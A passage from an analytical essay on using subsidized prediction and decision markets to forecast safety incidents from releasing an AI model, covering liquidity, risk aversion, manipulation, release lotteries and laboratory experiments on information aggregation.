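Few evaluators would value the gambles in the table as highly as a $50,000 fee. In the standard model, where attitudes to risk don't change with wealth, an evaluator who would just about accept a coin flip to win $1 million or lose $500,000 has a risk tolerance of about $1 million. With b at $690,000, the chance to test M and trade on the result is worth only about $30,000 to this evaluator, even if they trade less to limit their possible losses.

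To persuade the evaluator to run the test, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $2.1 million and be able to pay up to $4.8 million. It would pay about $83,000 on average, including $33,000 to compensate the evaluator for risk. The price would also be less informative, because after a flag the evaluator would stop buying at about 15 cents despite believing that the chance of an incident is 31%.

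Risk aversion also distorts reports under ordinary scoring rules. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a quadratic rule with a maximum payment of 100, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, while a report of 50% pays 75 either way. A cautious analyst may therefore report 50%. In a market, the safe choice is not to trade, so caution keeps the forecast near the current price instead of pulling it towards 50%.

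A sponsor rarely knows how risk-averse its traders are. *Subsidized Prediction Mechanisms for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dimitrov, Sami and Epelman, 2015) presents a randomized mechanism designed for this case, but its rewards must shrink exponentially as the number of traders grows.

### Three reasons for a wrong price

Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, split a price's error into three parts:

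- Sampling error is the gap between the truth and the price that the traders would reach by trading only with one another. It arises because their evidence is limited and noisy.
- Market-maker bias is the gap between that price and the one they would settle on with a market maker present.
- Convergence error is the gap between that settled price and the current one.

If traders are risk-averse and their beliefs don't change during trading, the settled price in an LMSR is a weighted average of the traders' beliefs and the opening price, calculated in log odds (the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Each trader's weight is their risk tolerance, and the opening price's weight is the liquidity parameter b. The market maker therefore affects the price like one more trader whose belief stays fixed at the opening price.

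Suppose all ten evaluators believe the chance of an incident is 30%, and each has a risk tolerance of $1,000. With b at $10,000, the price settles at about 18 cents. With b at $690,000, enough to pay for the test, it settles at about 10.2 cents, so the sponsor learns almost nothing from the evaluators even though all ten agree. To get the price up to 27 cents, they would need a combined risk tolerance of about $5.6 million. Dudík and colleagues advise setting b in proportion to the money traders are willing to risk.

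The effect of b on how quickly prices converge depends on whether one counts dollars or trades. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) warns that prices may converge slowly in a very liquid market, meaning one with a large b. An evaluator with $5,000 to stake can push the price from 10 to 45 cents when b is $10,000, but only to 10.7 cents when b is $690,000.

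Dudík and colleagues prove, however, that a larger b brings the price to its settled level in fewer trades. With a small b, each trader moves the price most of the way to their own belief and the next moves it back, so traders need many rounds to build up the positions they want. With a large b, they can buy what they want in one trade while barely moving the price. The price then settles quickly, but too close to where it opened. In simulations with ten traders, larger values of b gave smaller errors in short markets but larger errors in long ones.

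Changing b does not reduce sampling error. If evaluators' mistakes are independent, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of evaluators, so 40 would have about half the error of ten. If all 40 read the same test logs, their mistakes would overlap, and adding people would help much less. Dudík and colleagues do not analyze these shared mistakes.

### Trading with people who know less

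Without a subsidy, ten specialists might never trade with one another, because each would take an offer to bet as a sign that the other side knows something. They need to trade with people who bet for reasons other than better information. In *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish, who argue that prediction markets lack such people. In their account, savers stay away because winnings come from other traders rather than from a growing economy, and gamblers prefer quick results. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found £5,190 bet on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a minor tennis match in progress. A 180-day contract on whether an official channel will receive a safety report seems unlikely to appeal to either group.

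The subsidy takes the place of these traders, but it doesn't push the price back after the evaluator corrects it. If uninformed traders pushed it back to 10 cents, the evaluator could profit from the same test again. That would halve the b needed to pay for the test, to about $345,000, whereas without them the sponsor pays for the whole test.

Whitaker and Mazlish doubt that sponsors will want to pay. A subsidized market has to reward enough people to form a crowd, while a government agency or company can hire one team of analysts, who also explain their reasoning. If the market price is public, others can use it without paying. This matters less to a regulator with a decision to make than to a charity hoping others will share the cost.

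### What a subsidy can't make up for cheaply

Besides someone to win money from, traders need clear rules, quick payment, a good chance that the contract will pay out at all, and some confidence that they aren't trading against people who already know the answer. A big enough subsidy can make up for weaknesses in any of these, but fixing them directly is usually cheaper.

Slow payment is particularly expensive here. With b at $690,000, an evaluator with a clean test result must deposit about $900,000 to move the price to 2.7 cents, and expects to make about $28,000. If the money could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, tying it up for 180 days costs about $22,000. The sponsor could pay interest on deposits or hold them in safe bonds that keep earning interest. It should also charge no trading fees.

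Refunds also weaken the incentive. If developers called off three in ten releases regardless of test results, b would have to rise to about $980,000 to pay for the same test. Compensating traders for their time when a contract is canceled might cost less.

Hidden information is harder to deal with, because it's what the sponsor is trying to buy. If outside evaluators think the developer's staff already know the answer and are trading, the evaluators may leave, and the sponsor alone would fund the staff's winnings. The sponsor could publish all completed test results before trading opens, so that evaluators compete on questions nobody has checked yet. Or it could accept a market of a few insiders, which would have less noise but fewer people to notice the insiders' mistakes.

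### Giving evaluators money to trade with

One response to the shortage of capital is to give traders more money. In the model in *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014), people with more money to invest have more reason to research the outcome, because a better forecast protects a larger stake, and their trades move the price more. Giving every trader more money usually brings the price closer to the truth, even if many of them start with mistaken opinions. But the model's traders are indifferent to risk and trade in a market without an LMSR. With an LMSR, extra money stops helping once an evaluator can afford to move the price all the way to their belief.

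It also matters who bears the losses, because an evaluator who can't lose money may earn more by guessing than by testing. Suppose the sponsor lends each evaluator $900,000, lets them keep any profit and absorbs any loss. An evaluator who tests M and trades honestly would make about $50,000 on average after paying for the test. One who skips the test and buys incident contracts until the price reaches 31 cents would make about $77,000 on average, because they would gain $773,000 one time in ten and lose nothing otherwise.

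Giving the money outright avoids this problem but costs far more than the test. Evaluators could instead use one fund for contracts on many models, so that gains on some offset losses on others. But the profit on each contract has a standard deviation of about $264,000, so even over 25 unrelated contracts, the average profit would typically be about $53,000 above or below the expected $50,000.

The sponsor could also drop the market and pay one evaluator under a rule that never requires the evaluator to pay money back. Liu and Saona look for the rule that, under a cap on payments, would persuade a forecaster to buy the most expensive test. For a yes-or-no question, a simple bet on whether the chance is above or below the starting estimate is enough. For the $50,000 test and an evaluator indifferent to risk, the bet would pay about $833,000 for saying "above 10%" if an incident follows, or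 about $93,000 for saying "below 10%" if none does. The sponsor's worst-case loss would be about half of what it would be under the LMSR, and the evaluator could lose only the cost of the test. But the sponsor would pay about $133,000 on average, and the evaluator would have no financial reason to be precise, since it would earn the same for reporting 11% or 60%.

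## When the price decides whether the model is released

The calculations so far assume that the decision to release M does not depend on the price. But a sponsor who pays for a probability usually wants to act on it. The example contract is a conditional contract, because the sponsor cancels it and refunds the traders if M is never released. A sponsor who uses the prices of such contracts to choose between actions is running a decision market, which Hanson proposed in 1999. The sponsor could be a developer, or a regulator with the power to block a release.

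### Warnings that earn nothing

Suppose the sponsor will release M only if the market closes at 15 cents or less. The price is 10 cents, and the last evaluator to trade believes the chance of an incident is 30%. If they raise the price to 30 cents, the sponsor holds M back and returns their money, so they earn nothing for the warning. If they stop at 15 cents, the sponsor releases M and they expect to make about $820. An evaluator who believes the chance is only 2% can lower the price to 2 cents and expect to make $510, because the sponsor still releases M.

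Giving every option its own contract doesn't solve this. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, depending on which is more likely to make a profit according to market prices. The prices imply a 67% chance for solar and 40% for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 33%. If the expert reports both beliefs truthfully, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar contract and pays the expert nothing. If the expert reports 33% for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert thinks is the worse investment, and the expert profits from having corrected solar's price.

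### A low price that only reflects the screening

Even if everyone trades honestly, the price may reflect a different risk from the one the sponsor needs to know. Suppose the sponsor announces that it will run the $50,000 test from the previous section and release M only if the result is clean. Releasing M without the test would carry a 10% chance of an incident. But traders get their money back if the test flags M, so they need to consider only the risk after a clean result, and they will price the contract at 2.7 cents before anyone has run the test. If the sponsor then skipped the test and released M because the price was low, it would be accepting a 10% risk.

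A conditional price estimates how often incidents follow a release, which may differ from the effect of choosing to release. The blogger Dynomight makes this point about decision markets in general in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (futarchy is Hanson's proposal to govern by such markets). An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, describes an election in which a society governed by decision markets makes the wrong choice for this reason. Confusing the two quantities can also make a good action look bad. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) imagine a health program that is politically feasible only when many people are dying. Market prices could correctly imply more deaths with the program than without it, even if the program saves lives.

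Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If the contract counted only releases chosen by lottery, it would trade at 10 cents, because the lottery does not depend on the test.

### Releasing a dangerous model by lottery

A lottery can also restore the reward for warnings. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves that a decision market can make honest reporting the best strategy for every trade only if each action keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices. Suppose the sponsor will never release M once the price passes 15 cents. Two evaluators who put the probability at 30% and 60% then expect the same payment from any given report above that price, so no payment rule can give both of them a reason to tell the truth.

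The sponsor must also divide each payment by the probability that it would choose the action it took. The 2014 paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely grades, unless those questions count for proportionally more when they are graded.

In the example, the sponsor could always release M if the price is 15 cents or less, and release it with a 5% chance if the price is higher. It doesn't need to hold M back at random at the lower prices, because no contract depends on what happens when M is held back. If it releases M at a higher price, the sponsor multiplies all gains and losses by 20. An evaluator who correctly moves the price from 10 to 30 cents then expects to make about $1,540, the same as if M were certain to be released. The sponsor's average loss doesn't change either, but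 its worst-case loss rises to about $460,000.

| Chance of release at high prices | Payments multiplied by | Sponsor's worst-case loss | Deposit needed to move the price from 10 to 30 cents | Overall chance of an incident if the price is correct at 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $23,030 | $2,510 | 30% |
| 25% | 4 | $92,100 | $10,050 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 20 | $460,500 | $50,300 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 100 | $2.3 million | $251,300 | 0.3% |

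If b is $690,000, which is enough to pay for the test, a 5% lottery would raise the worst-case loss to about $32 million. The larger bets also deter cautious evaluators. An evaluator with a risk tolerance of $100,000 would refuse to move the price from 10 to 30 cents in a single trade, even though the expected profit is $1,540.

The sponsor can wait until trading closes to choose the chance of release, as long as evaluators know it will never be zero. Chen and colleagues show how to find the smallest chance that a budget allows. With a budget of $100,000, the sponsor would need at least an 11% chance of release if the market closed at 30 cents, and at least 23% if it closed near $1. So the sponsor must make release more likely as the price becomes more alarming.

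Chen and colleagues concede that randomizing is "simply not credible behavior", and their example is only about hiring a slower software developer. Releasing M could do far more harm. If the risk of an incident is 30% and an incident would do $1 billion of damage, a 5% chance of release costs the public $15 million on average, nearly 10,000 times what the evaluator expects to earn for the warning. Randomizing only in close cases wouldn't help, because warnings about the most dangerous models would again earn nothing.

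A limited release is easier to defend. The lottery could be between holding M back and giving it to a small group of vetted users under close monitoring. But the contract would be about incidents in the pilot, which should be much rarer. If the pilot carried one-thirtieth of the risk, the opening price would be about a third of a cent, and an evaluator who correctly tripled it would expect to make $43 instead of $1,540. The sponsor would also have to judge how well a lack of incidents in the pilot predicts a lack of incidents in a full release. A contract on something more common, such as users getting past M's safeguards, would probably work better.

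Two other designs avoid the lottery by giving up part of the market. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report at the same time without seeing one another's answers. Under certain conditions, their uncertainty about the other reports replaces the lottery, so the final decision need not be random. But the evaluators can't learn from one another's trades.

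In the other design, from Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper, the sponsor asks a single expert to recommend an action and aligns the expert's pay with its own interests. Suppose the sponsor would accept a risk of up to 10%. It could pay an evaluator $90,000 for recommending that it hold M back. For recommending release, it would pay $100,000 if no incident follows and nothing if one does. An evaluator who believes the chance of an incident is 30% expects $70,000 from recommending release, so they recommend holding back. This design pays for warnings and costs at most $100,000, but it gives the sponsor one person's recommendation instead of a pooled probability. Extending it to several experts remains an open problem.

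### What traders did in an experiment

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested whether people take advantage of these incentives. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and excluded nearly half for failing a quiz on the rules. Each remaining participant saw two urns of 100 balls and knew how many in each were black, either 32 or 68. Participants traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn, using a logarithmic market scoring rule. A computer played a decision maker who wanted to draw a black ball but didn't know what the urns held.

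In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone for eight rounds under one of four rules. The computer either drew from both urns or drew from only one, which it chose at random, by the higher price, or by a lottery that favored the higher price. When it drew from only one urn, it canceled the contracts on the other. The team set the opening prices so that misleading the computer would sometimes be profitable, and on average it paid about five times as much as honest trading.

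People did distort the prices by lying, but not by much. When they could profit from lying, the pricing errors in the two markets totaled about 33 points if the computer drew from both urns, and about 6 points more if it used the prices to choose. The worse urn ended up with the higher price 17% of the time when the computer drew from both urns, 19% when it chose at random and 22% under each of the rules that used prices. The lottery didn't reduce the lying, and its randomness raised the share of wrong choices to 40%.

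In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs. Errors were 0.6 points lower when the computer chose the urn with the higher price than when it chose at random, with a standard error of 5 points. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but the data are too noisy to establish that. An increase of 6 points, as in the first experiment, is still plausible.

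Teschner and colleagues don't mention dividing payments by the chance of each draw, so they probably didn't test the full remedy that Chen and colleagues propose. Participants in the experiment earned about $2.50 each and had no stake in which urn the computer chose. Most people may trade honestly out of habit, as Teschner's team suggests. But a contract on M might attract only one informed trader, and the experiment did find manipulation in that situation. The rewards for manipulation could also be much larger.

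### People who gain or lose from the release

Many of the people who know M best work for its developer and may own shares in the company. According to *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023), proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only from people who have no such outside interest in the decision.

Suppose the market has correctly reached 30 cents, and someone who wants M released pushes it back to 15 just before the close. With b at $10,000, this costs them about $720 on average and at most $6,930. With b at $690,000, the average cost is about $50,000, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Other evaluators have no financial reason to correct the price, because raising it again would cancel the contract.

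A rival can block a release for free by raising the price from 2 to 16 cents at the last minute, because the rival gets a full refund when the sponsor holds M back. If there is still time to trade, an honest evaluator could expect to make about $1,100 by returning the price to 2 cents, so the market is better at correcting false alarms than false reassurance. A 5% lottery with scaled payments would cost the rival about $1,100 on average and reward evaluators for correcting errors in either direction.

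A random closing time makes last-minute trades riskier. Teschner and colleagues report that the American Civics Exchange, which gives prizes for trading on politics, adopted one after traders moved prices just before its monthly deadline. But a random closing time doesn't remove the motive to manipulate the price. The 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues describes a proposal to compensate experts when the decision goes against their interests, so that they have no stake in the outcome. If an employee's shares would gain $1 million from the release, the sponsor would have to pay that employee $1 million for holding M back, and it would need to know how much the employee stood to gain.

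Barring everyone with a conflict would exclude much of the evidence. A more practical rule would let the developer's staff submit evidence but not trade, and require everyone else to trade under their own name and declare their interests. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* reaches a similar conclusion about cryptocurrency projects that let markets approve proposals. It describes how proposers can raise the price that favors approval without improving the proposal, and argues that human reviewers are still necessary.

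### Settling on tests that nobody has run yet

A contract that pays on something the sponsor can observe without releasing M would avoid both the refunds and the lottery. The simplest candidate is a safety test. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, by Alan Chan of the research organization GovAI, proposes "prediction evaluations". In its version for regulators, the developer first submits its own test results. The regulator then designs new tests of the same kind of task with a wider range of inputs and describes them to the developer, who predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator runs the tests and grades the predictions. If they are little better than chance, the regulator can require more testing or block the release.

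Chan doesn't propose a market, but a sponsor could open contracts on the same held-out tests and pay traders within days, whether or not it released M. The sponsor could also use the lottery harmlessly by opening contracts on 100 tests, running five chosen at random, and multiplying the payments on those five by 20. Its worst-case loss would be the same as if it ran all 100, but it would pay to run only five.

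The predictions would be honest only if traders couldn't run the tests themselves. Chan suggests a monitored environment that limits the predictor's time, computing power and access to the model. The limits can't be too strict, or even someone who understood the model well would fail. He also warns that penalizing a developer more for underestimating a model's capabilities than for overestimating them would encourage the developer to exaggerate them. A sponsor can avoid this by basing payment on a proper scoring rule and setting a cautious release threshold instead.

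The proposal comes with no proof or trial. Chan admits that people may be generally bad at predicting test results, and that the money may be better spent on more tests. The sponsor also can't learn more about the risk from a market on test results than from the tests themselves. Even if traders predicted the $50,000 test perfectly, the sponsor would face a 2.7% chance of an incident after a clean result. Such a market is most useful when tests are too expensive to run on every model, or when the sponsor wants to learn which evaluators to trust.

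### Settling on the last evaluator's report

The design by Srinivasan and colleagues needs no outcome, so a sponsor could use it to forecast what M would do if released, even when the sponsor holds M back. Evaluators report one at a time, and each sees the earlier reports. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of ending. The final report stands in for the truth, so a contract pays the probability in that report instead of $1 or nothing. With b at $10,000, an evaluator who moves the price from 10 to 20 cents makes about $1,250 if the final report is 30%. The last few evaluators receive a flat fee because their reports came too close to the end for the final report to test them fairly.

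An early evaluator could profit by misleading the final one. Evaluators earn more for agreeing with the final report when that report is more confident, which tempts them to exaggerate. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this temptation weakens as more evaluators with independent evidence report between the early evaluator and the final one. With enough of them, no evaluator gains by lying if they expect everyone else to be honest.

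For evaluators whose tests are as accurate as the $50,000 one, the formula requires six more reports after each report that is scored. In a market that averaged ten reports, six people would get the flat fee and four would be paid for accuracy. Evaluators wouldn't know in advance which group they would be in, and each would have about a 53% chance of being scored. The market would run past ten reports about a third of the time, so the sponsor would need more than ten evaluators.

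The proof assumes that evaluators are rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent once the outcome is known. Evaluators who read the same test logs don't meet the last condition, and neither do the two in the earlier cyberattack example, whose evidence was complementary. The proof also assumes that evidence is free. If each evaluator has to pay $50,000 for a test, the chance of receiving only a flat fee makes testing less attractive, and the early evaluators' pay depends on the later ones having tested. In a second equilibrium, everyone repeats the opening price, earning nothing for accuracy but avoiding the cost of a test.

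Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) doubts that markets settled on their own prices will work, and calls them "a bubble without a fundamental value". It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organizers settled it on the final prices because the replications took too long. The market got 75% of the outcomes right, but the traders had expected real results to settle it, so its success is little evidence of how markets perform when traders know that no result is coming.

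### Settling on the evidence itself

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that pays traders to disclose their evidence as well as their probabilities. Later evaluators could then check whether the price already reflects the test logs they have read.

The market maker lowers b each time someone submits good evidence. Suppose the price is 10 cents, and an evaluator submits a test log that lowers b from $10,000 to $8,000 without moving the price. The evaluator collects about $4,610 if an incident occurs and $210 if not, which averages $650 if the price is right. They can't lose money, so the payment should appeal to cautious evaluators. The sponsor's worst-case loss stays at $23,030. Hossain and colleagues prove that when an outside event settles the contract, a trader does best by submitting all their evidence and reporting their true belief.

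These figures apply when traders report probabilities directly. If they buy contracts instead, lowering b changes the price even when nobody trades. In the example, the price would fall from 10 cents to 6, even if the log showed that M was dangerous. The sponsor could prevent this by adjusting the contract counts whenever b changes, as in the gradual method of Dudík, Frongillo and Vaughan.

The market can also settle itself after collecting a set number of pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues' main example is a market for predicting which of several AI models is best at a task, with test questions as the evidence. Each model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly, and the winner is drawn by a lottery that favors higher scores. The lottery limits how much a trader can gain by withholding questions that hurt their side, and a more random lottery reduces that gain further.

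But the protection makes the price much less informative. Suppose the contract is on which of two models is safer, each piece of evidence favors one of them, and one trader holds 100 of the 1,000 pieces needed. To keep this trader from shifting either model's chance of winning by more than five percentage points, the lottery must be so random that a model favored by 90% of the evidence wins only 69% of the time. If the limit is one percentage point, even a model favored by all the evidence wins only 55% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the lottery and look at the evidence directly. In that case, the sponsor is paying mainly for a set of tests, and the price matters little.

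Honesty here depends on a reliable judge. Hossain and colleagues use a large language model, which rejects evidence that is irrelevant, wrong or duplicated. Traders can challenge a ruling by staking money, which they lose if the model stands by its decision after reading their argument. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure. An error matters more when the evidence settles the contract, because a trader who gets fabricated evidence accepted could profit from both the evidence payment and their bets. Like Srinivasan and colleagues, they assume that traders already have their evidence. The $650 payment might persuade an evaluator to share an old test log, but it would not cover a new $50,000 test.

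## Laboratory experiments with a handful of traders

If the example contract closes at 30 cents and no incident follows, the sponsor still can't tell whether the price was wrong. A laboratory experimenter can judge a single price, because they hand out all the evidence and can calculate what it implies when combined. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) gave each of eight traders a private clue that had a two-thirds chance of being right about whether a contract would pay. If five clues indicate that it will pay and three that it won't, the combined probability is 80%, so the price should be 80% of the payout whether or not the contract pays. Laboratory groups usually have three to eight traders, about the size of a panel that might judge M.

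### Four ways to ask three students

*Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) compared four ways of pooling what three people know. The participants were Caltech undergraduates with no experience of prediction markets, who earned about $35 each.

In the simple task, the experimenters chose at random between a coin that landed heads 20% of the time and one that landed heads 40% of the time. Each student privately saw two to four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to predict another flip. The complex task used three coins, two of which tended to match, and the students didn't know which coin was which. Each student saw all three coins flipped together three, five or seven times, and the group had to put a probability on each of the eight possible results of another flip.

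Each group used two of these methods, for eight rounds each:

- an order book, with one contract for each outcome;
- racetrack betting, in which people who bet on the actual outcome share the pool;
- a logarithmic market scoring rule;
- an iterated poll, in which the students stated their probabilities five times and saw the group's average each time. A logarithmic scoring rule then paid everyone according to the final average.

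| | Order book | Racetrack betting | Market scoring rule | Iterated poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, simple task | 0.262 | 0.295 | 0.419 | 0.266 |
| Average error, complex task | 0.696 | 0.605 | 0.527 | 0.418 |
| Complex rounds in which the forecast moved the wrong way | 41% | 30% | 22% | 9% |
| Simple rounds that beat the starting probabilities | 38% | 39% | 36% | 41% |
| Complex rounds that beat the starting probabilities | 0% | 4% | 25% | 31% |

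The error is the distance between the group's forecast and the forecast implied by all the flips together, so zero is perfect. In the complex task, the poll's error was clearly smaller than the order book's. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would appear less than once in a thousand times.

The evidence is much weaker for a sponsor choosing between a poll and an automated market maker. The poll had smaller errors than the scoring rule in both tasks, but chance alone would produce gaps that large about 10% of the time in the simple task and 32% in the complex one. Even these percentages may be too low, because the 32 rounds for each method came from only four groups, and different students used the poll and the scoring rule.

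None of the methods did well in absolute terms. The "starting probabilities" in the table are calculated from the known odds of the coins, before anyone sees a flip. In most rounds, the experimenters would have forecast better by using these and ignoring the students. In the complex task, though, the scoring rule opened at equal odds for all eight outcomes, so the traders first had to correct the opening prices. A sponsor who follows Hanson's advice and opens at its own best estimate would spare them that work.

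The order book and racetrack needed no subsidy, while the scoring rule and the poll needed one that averaged 26 cents per student per round in the simple task and 35 cents in the complex one. For a group of three, that is about 78 cents and $1.05 a round.

The students traded in every round, although thin-market theory predicts that an unsubsidized order book with three traders will often have no trades. The students had little else to do in the laboratory, whereas busy evaluators could easily ignore a market.

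### Why the poll did better

One of the four explanations Healy and colleagues offer is that everyone in the poll earned the same amount from the same final average, so nobody could profit by misleading the others. To look for bluffing, they counted people who moved the forecast away from the right answer and later moved it back. They found 14 in the order book, 12 in racetrack betting, 5 under the scoring rule and 3 in the poll.

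The subsidy also gave students a reason to take part. Racetrack betting had no subsidy, and nobody placed a bet in 13 of its 64 rounds.

In the order book, three people had to divide their attention among eight contracts. Students made 5 trades a minute when there were two outcomes but only 2.6 when there were eight, and they left obvious mistakes uncorrected. For instance, the chance of three tails was 32% whichever coin was which, so anyone could have priced that contract without private evidence, but the order book's prices for it were less accurate than those of any other method.

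These explanations show why the poll beat the order book, but they apply almost as well to the scoring rule, which also pays a subsidy and lets a trader change all eight probabilities at once. The fourth explanation, averaging, better distinguishes the poll from the scoring rule. In the simple task, the last report in the poll was worse than average in 28 of 32 rounds, but the group's forecast was worse than average in only 8. Under the scoring rule, the last report is the forecast, and it was worse than average in 18 rounds. A sponsor could get some of the same protection by averaging the market price over several days instead of using the closing price.

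Averaging could work less well in a panel of ten where one person holds the important evidence. Suppose nine evaluators say 10% and the tenth has good reason to believe 30%. In a group of three, the informed person could bring the average up to 30% by reporting 70%. In a group of ten, even a report of 100% would raise it only to 19%. To reach 30%, the others would have to notice the report and raise their own, which they have a financial reason to do if they believe it. In the market, the informed evaluator could move the price to 30 cents alone if they could put up $2,510.

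The poll is also an expensive way to pay for new tests. It rewards every member for the group's accuracy, so an evaluator who buys the $50,000 test from the earlier example receives only a tenth of the total reward. For the evaluator to recover the cost of the test, the sponsor would have to spend about $500,000 on average, compared with $50,000 in the market. Commissioning the test and then polling people about the result would be far cheaper. The experiment couldn't show this problem because the students received their evidence free.

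### Hanson's more favorable verdict

*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) also used very small groups. In one setting, three people forecast three related yes-or-no variables, and in the other, six people forecast eight, which have 256 possible combinations. The paper compared simple markets with two kinds of combinatorial market, where people can trade on any combination of outcomes. A market maker ran one kind, and the other collected orders and matched them together. The comparison also included individuals who reported alone to a scoring rule, and two formulas for combining their reports.

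In *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, a later summary of the field, Hanson wrote that laboratory experiments had "confirmed feasibility and accuracy" for markets in which a few traders manage many related forecasts. Healy and colleagues' findings seem less favorable, but they were largely answering a different question from Ledyard and colleagues, who compared the market maker with simple markets and with people working in isolation, but not with an iterated poll. A panel whose members see one another's estimates and revise their own is a stronger competitor than a formula applied to ten separate answers.

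Where the comparisons overlap, the results are compatible. The scoring rule was significantly more accurate than the order book in Healy and colleagues' complex task, the kind of problem Hanson designed it for. It did worst in the simple task with two outcomes. The example contract also has two outcomes, so the scoring rule's best laboratory results come from problems unlike the sponsor's. Those results would be more relevant if the sponsor opened many linked contracts, such as one for each kind of incident under each kind of release.

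### Taking turns

Traders in a normal market choose when to trade, and the theory described earlier predicts that they will delay if their evidence is complementary. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested this in laboratory markets with market scoring rules. People traded in a fixed order in some markets and whenever they liked in others.

Prices were more accurate when people traded in a fixed order. As predicted, people in these markets delayed more when their evidence was complementary, and the market took longer to combine it. Theory also predicts more bluffing, like Alice's false report about her coin, when evidence is complementary, but Jian and Sami found no support for this. None of the predictions held when people could trade at any time.

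Bluffing may therefore be less of a danger than the theory suggests, at least among students with no outside interest in the price. Healy and colleagues also counted few suspicious trades under the scoring rule. But finding no more bluffing with one kind of evidence than with another doesn't prove that people never bluff.

A sponsor with ten evaluators could easily have them trade in a fixed order, with one turn each per week and a final round after the last test results are in. This would prevent a rush of trades in the closing minutes and show the sponsor which evaluators had looked at the price and chosen not to change it. But an evaluator who finds something alarming just after their turn might have to wait nearly a week to trade on it, so the sponsor would need another way to receive urgent warnings.

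Jian and Sami found no significant difference between asking people to state probabilities and asking them to buy and sell contracts. The sponsor can therefore let evaluators type in a probability, which is probably easier for people who have never traded.

### Evaluators who can't settle on one number

Students in a coin experiment can calculate a probability, but an evaluator who has found a partial way around M's safeguards may be able to say only that the risk is between 15% and 40%. In *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) studied cautious traders with this kind of range, who judge a trade by its expected result under the least favorable probability in the range.

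Under a proper scoring rule, such a trader does best to leave the price alone if it lies within their range, and otherwise to move it to the nearer end. An evaluator with a range of 15% to 40% would raise an opening price of 10 cents to 15, but lower an opening price of 50 cents to 40. The evaluator has the same evidence in both cases, so the sponsor's opening guess mostly determines the final price. An evaluator with a range of 5% to 25% wouldn't trade at 10 cents, even if they had spent weeks testing M.

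The market can also fail to combine evidence that would settle the question. Galanis and colleagues give the example of a contract on the 2016 Brexit referendum that pays $1 if Britain votes to leave. Suppose the vote will go ahead and Leave will win. One trader knows that the vote will go ahead but doesn't know who will win. Another knows that either Leave will win or the government will cancel the vote. Together they know enough to price the contract at $1.

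If the first trader assigned a single probability above zero to a Leave victory, they would raise the price from its opening level of zero. The second would then realize that the vote was going ahead and move the price to $1. But if the first trader has a range of probabilities that includes zero, they keep the price at zero, just as they would if they knew that the government had cancelled the vote. The second trader learns nothing and may also keep it there, in which case they agree on a price of zero for a contract worth $1. This failure can occur even when the range is extremely narrow, though it wouldn't occur in this example if the market opened at $1.

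Galanis and colleagues report that, as predicted, laboratory markets in ordinary yes-or-no contracts could fail to combine the evidence, and the opening price affected how well they combined it. Their remedy is a contract that pays a different amount in each situation, such as $3 if Leave wins, $2 if it loses and $1 if there is no vote. Here the first trader's price has to be between $2 and $3, so the second trader can infer that the vote is going ahead. The sponsor could similarly make payments depend on how serious an incident was. But Galanis and colleagues also prove that no contract works for every pattern of evidence, and the sponsor won't know the pattern in advance.

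A cheaper precaution is to ask evaluators for the range of probabilities they find plausible, as well as their trade. This would help the sponsor tell whether a price has stayed at 10 cents because eight people think 10% is about right or because nobody can rule it out. In the second case the sponsor has learned little, since the price mostly reflects its own initial guess.

### Clues that never reach the price

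Adding more traders does not guarantee a better price. In *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2011) had eight people trade a single contract over nine rounds, with a new clue arriving after each of the first eight. When each clue went privately to one trader, the market did not combine the clues at all. Prices settled at a level that had become customary within the group.

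Deck and colleagues' order-book markets did somewhat better before any manipulators joined. The correlation between average prices and the correct probabilities was 0.69 in one session and 0.59 in another where traders had more cash. But prices were much too high when the correct probability was low. In three rounds of the first session, seven of the eight clues indicated that the contract would be worthless, so the correct probability was 1.5%. The average prices in those rounds were 44, 53 and 56 on a scale of 0 to 100. A sponsor worried about a rare incident would need the market to be accurate at low probabilities.

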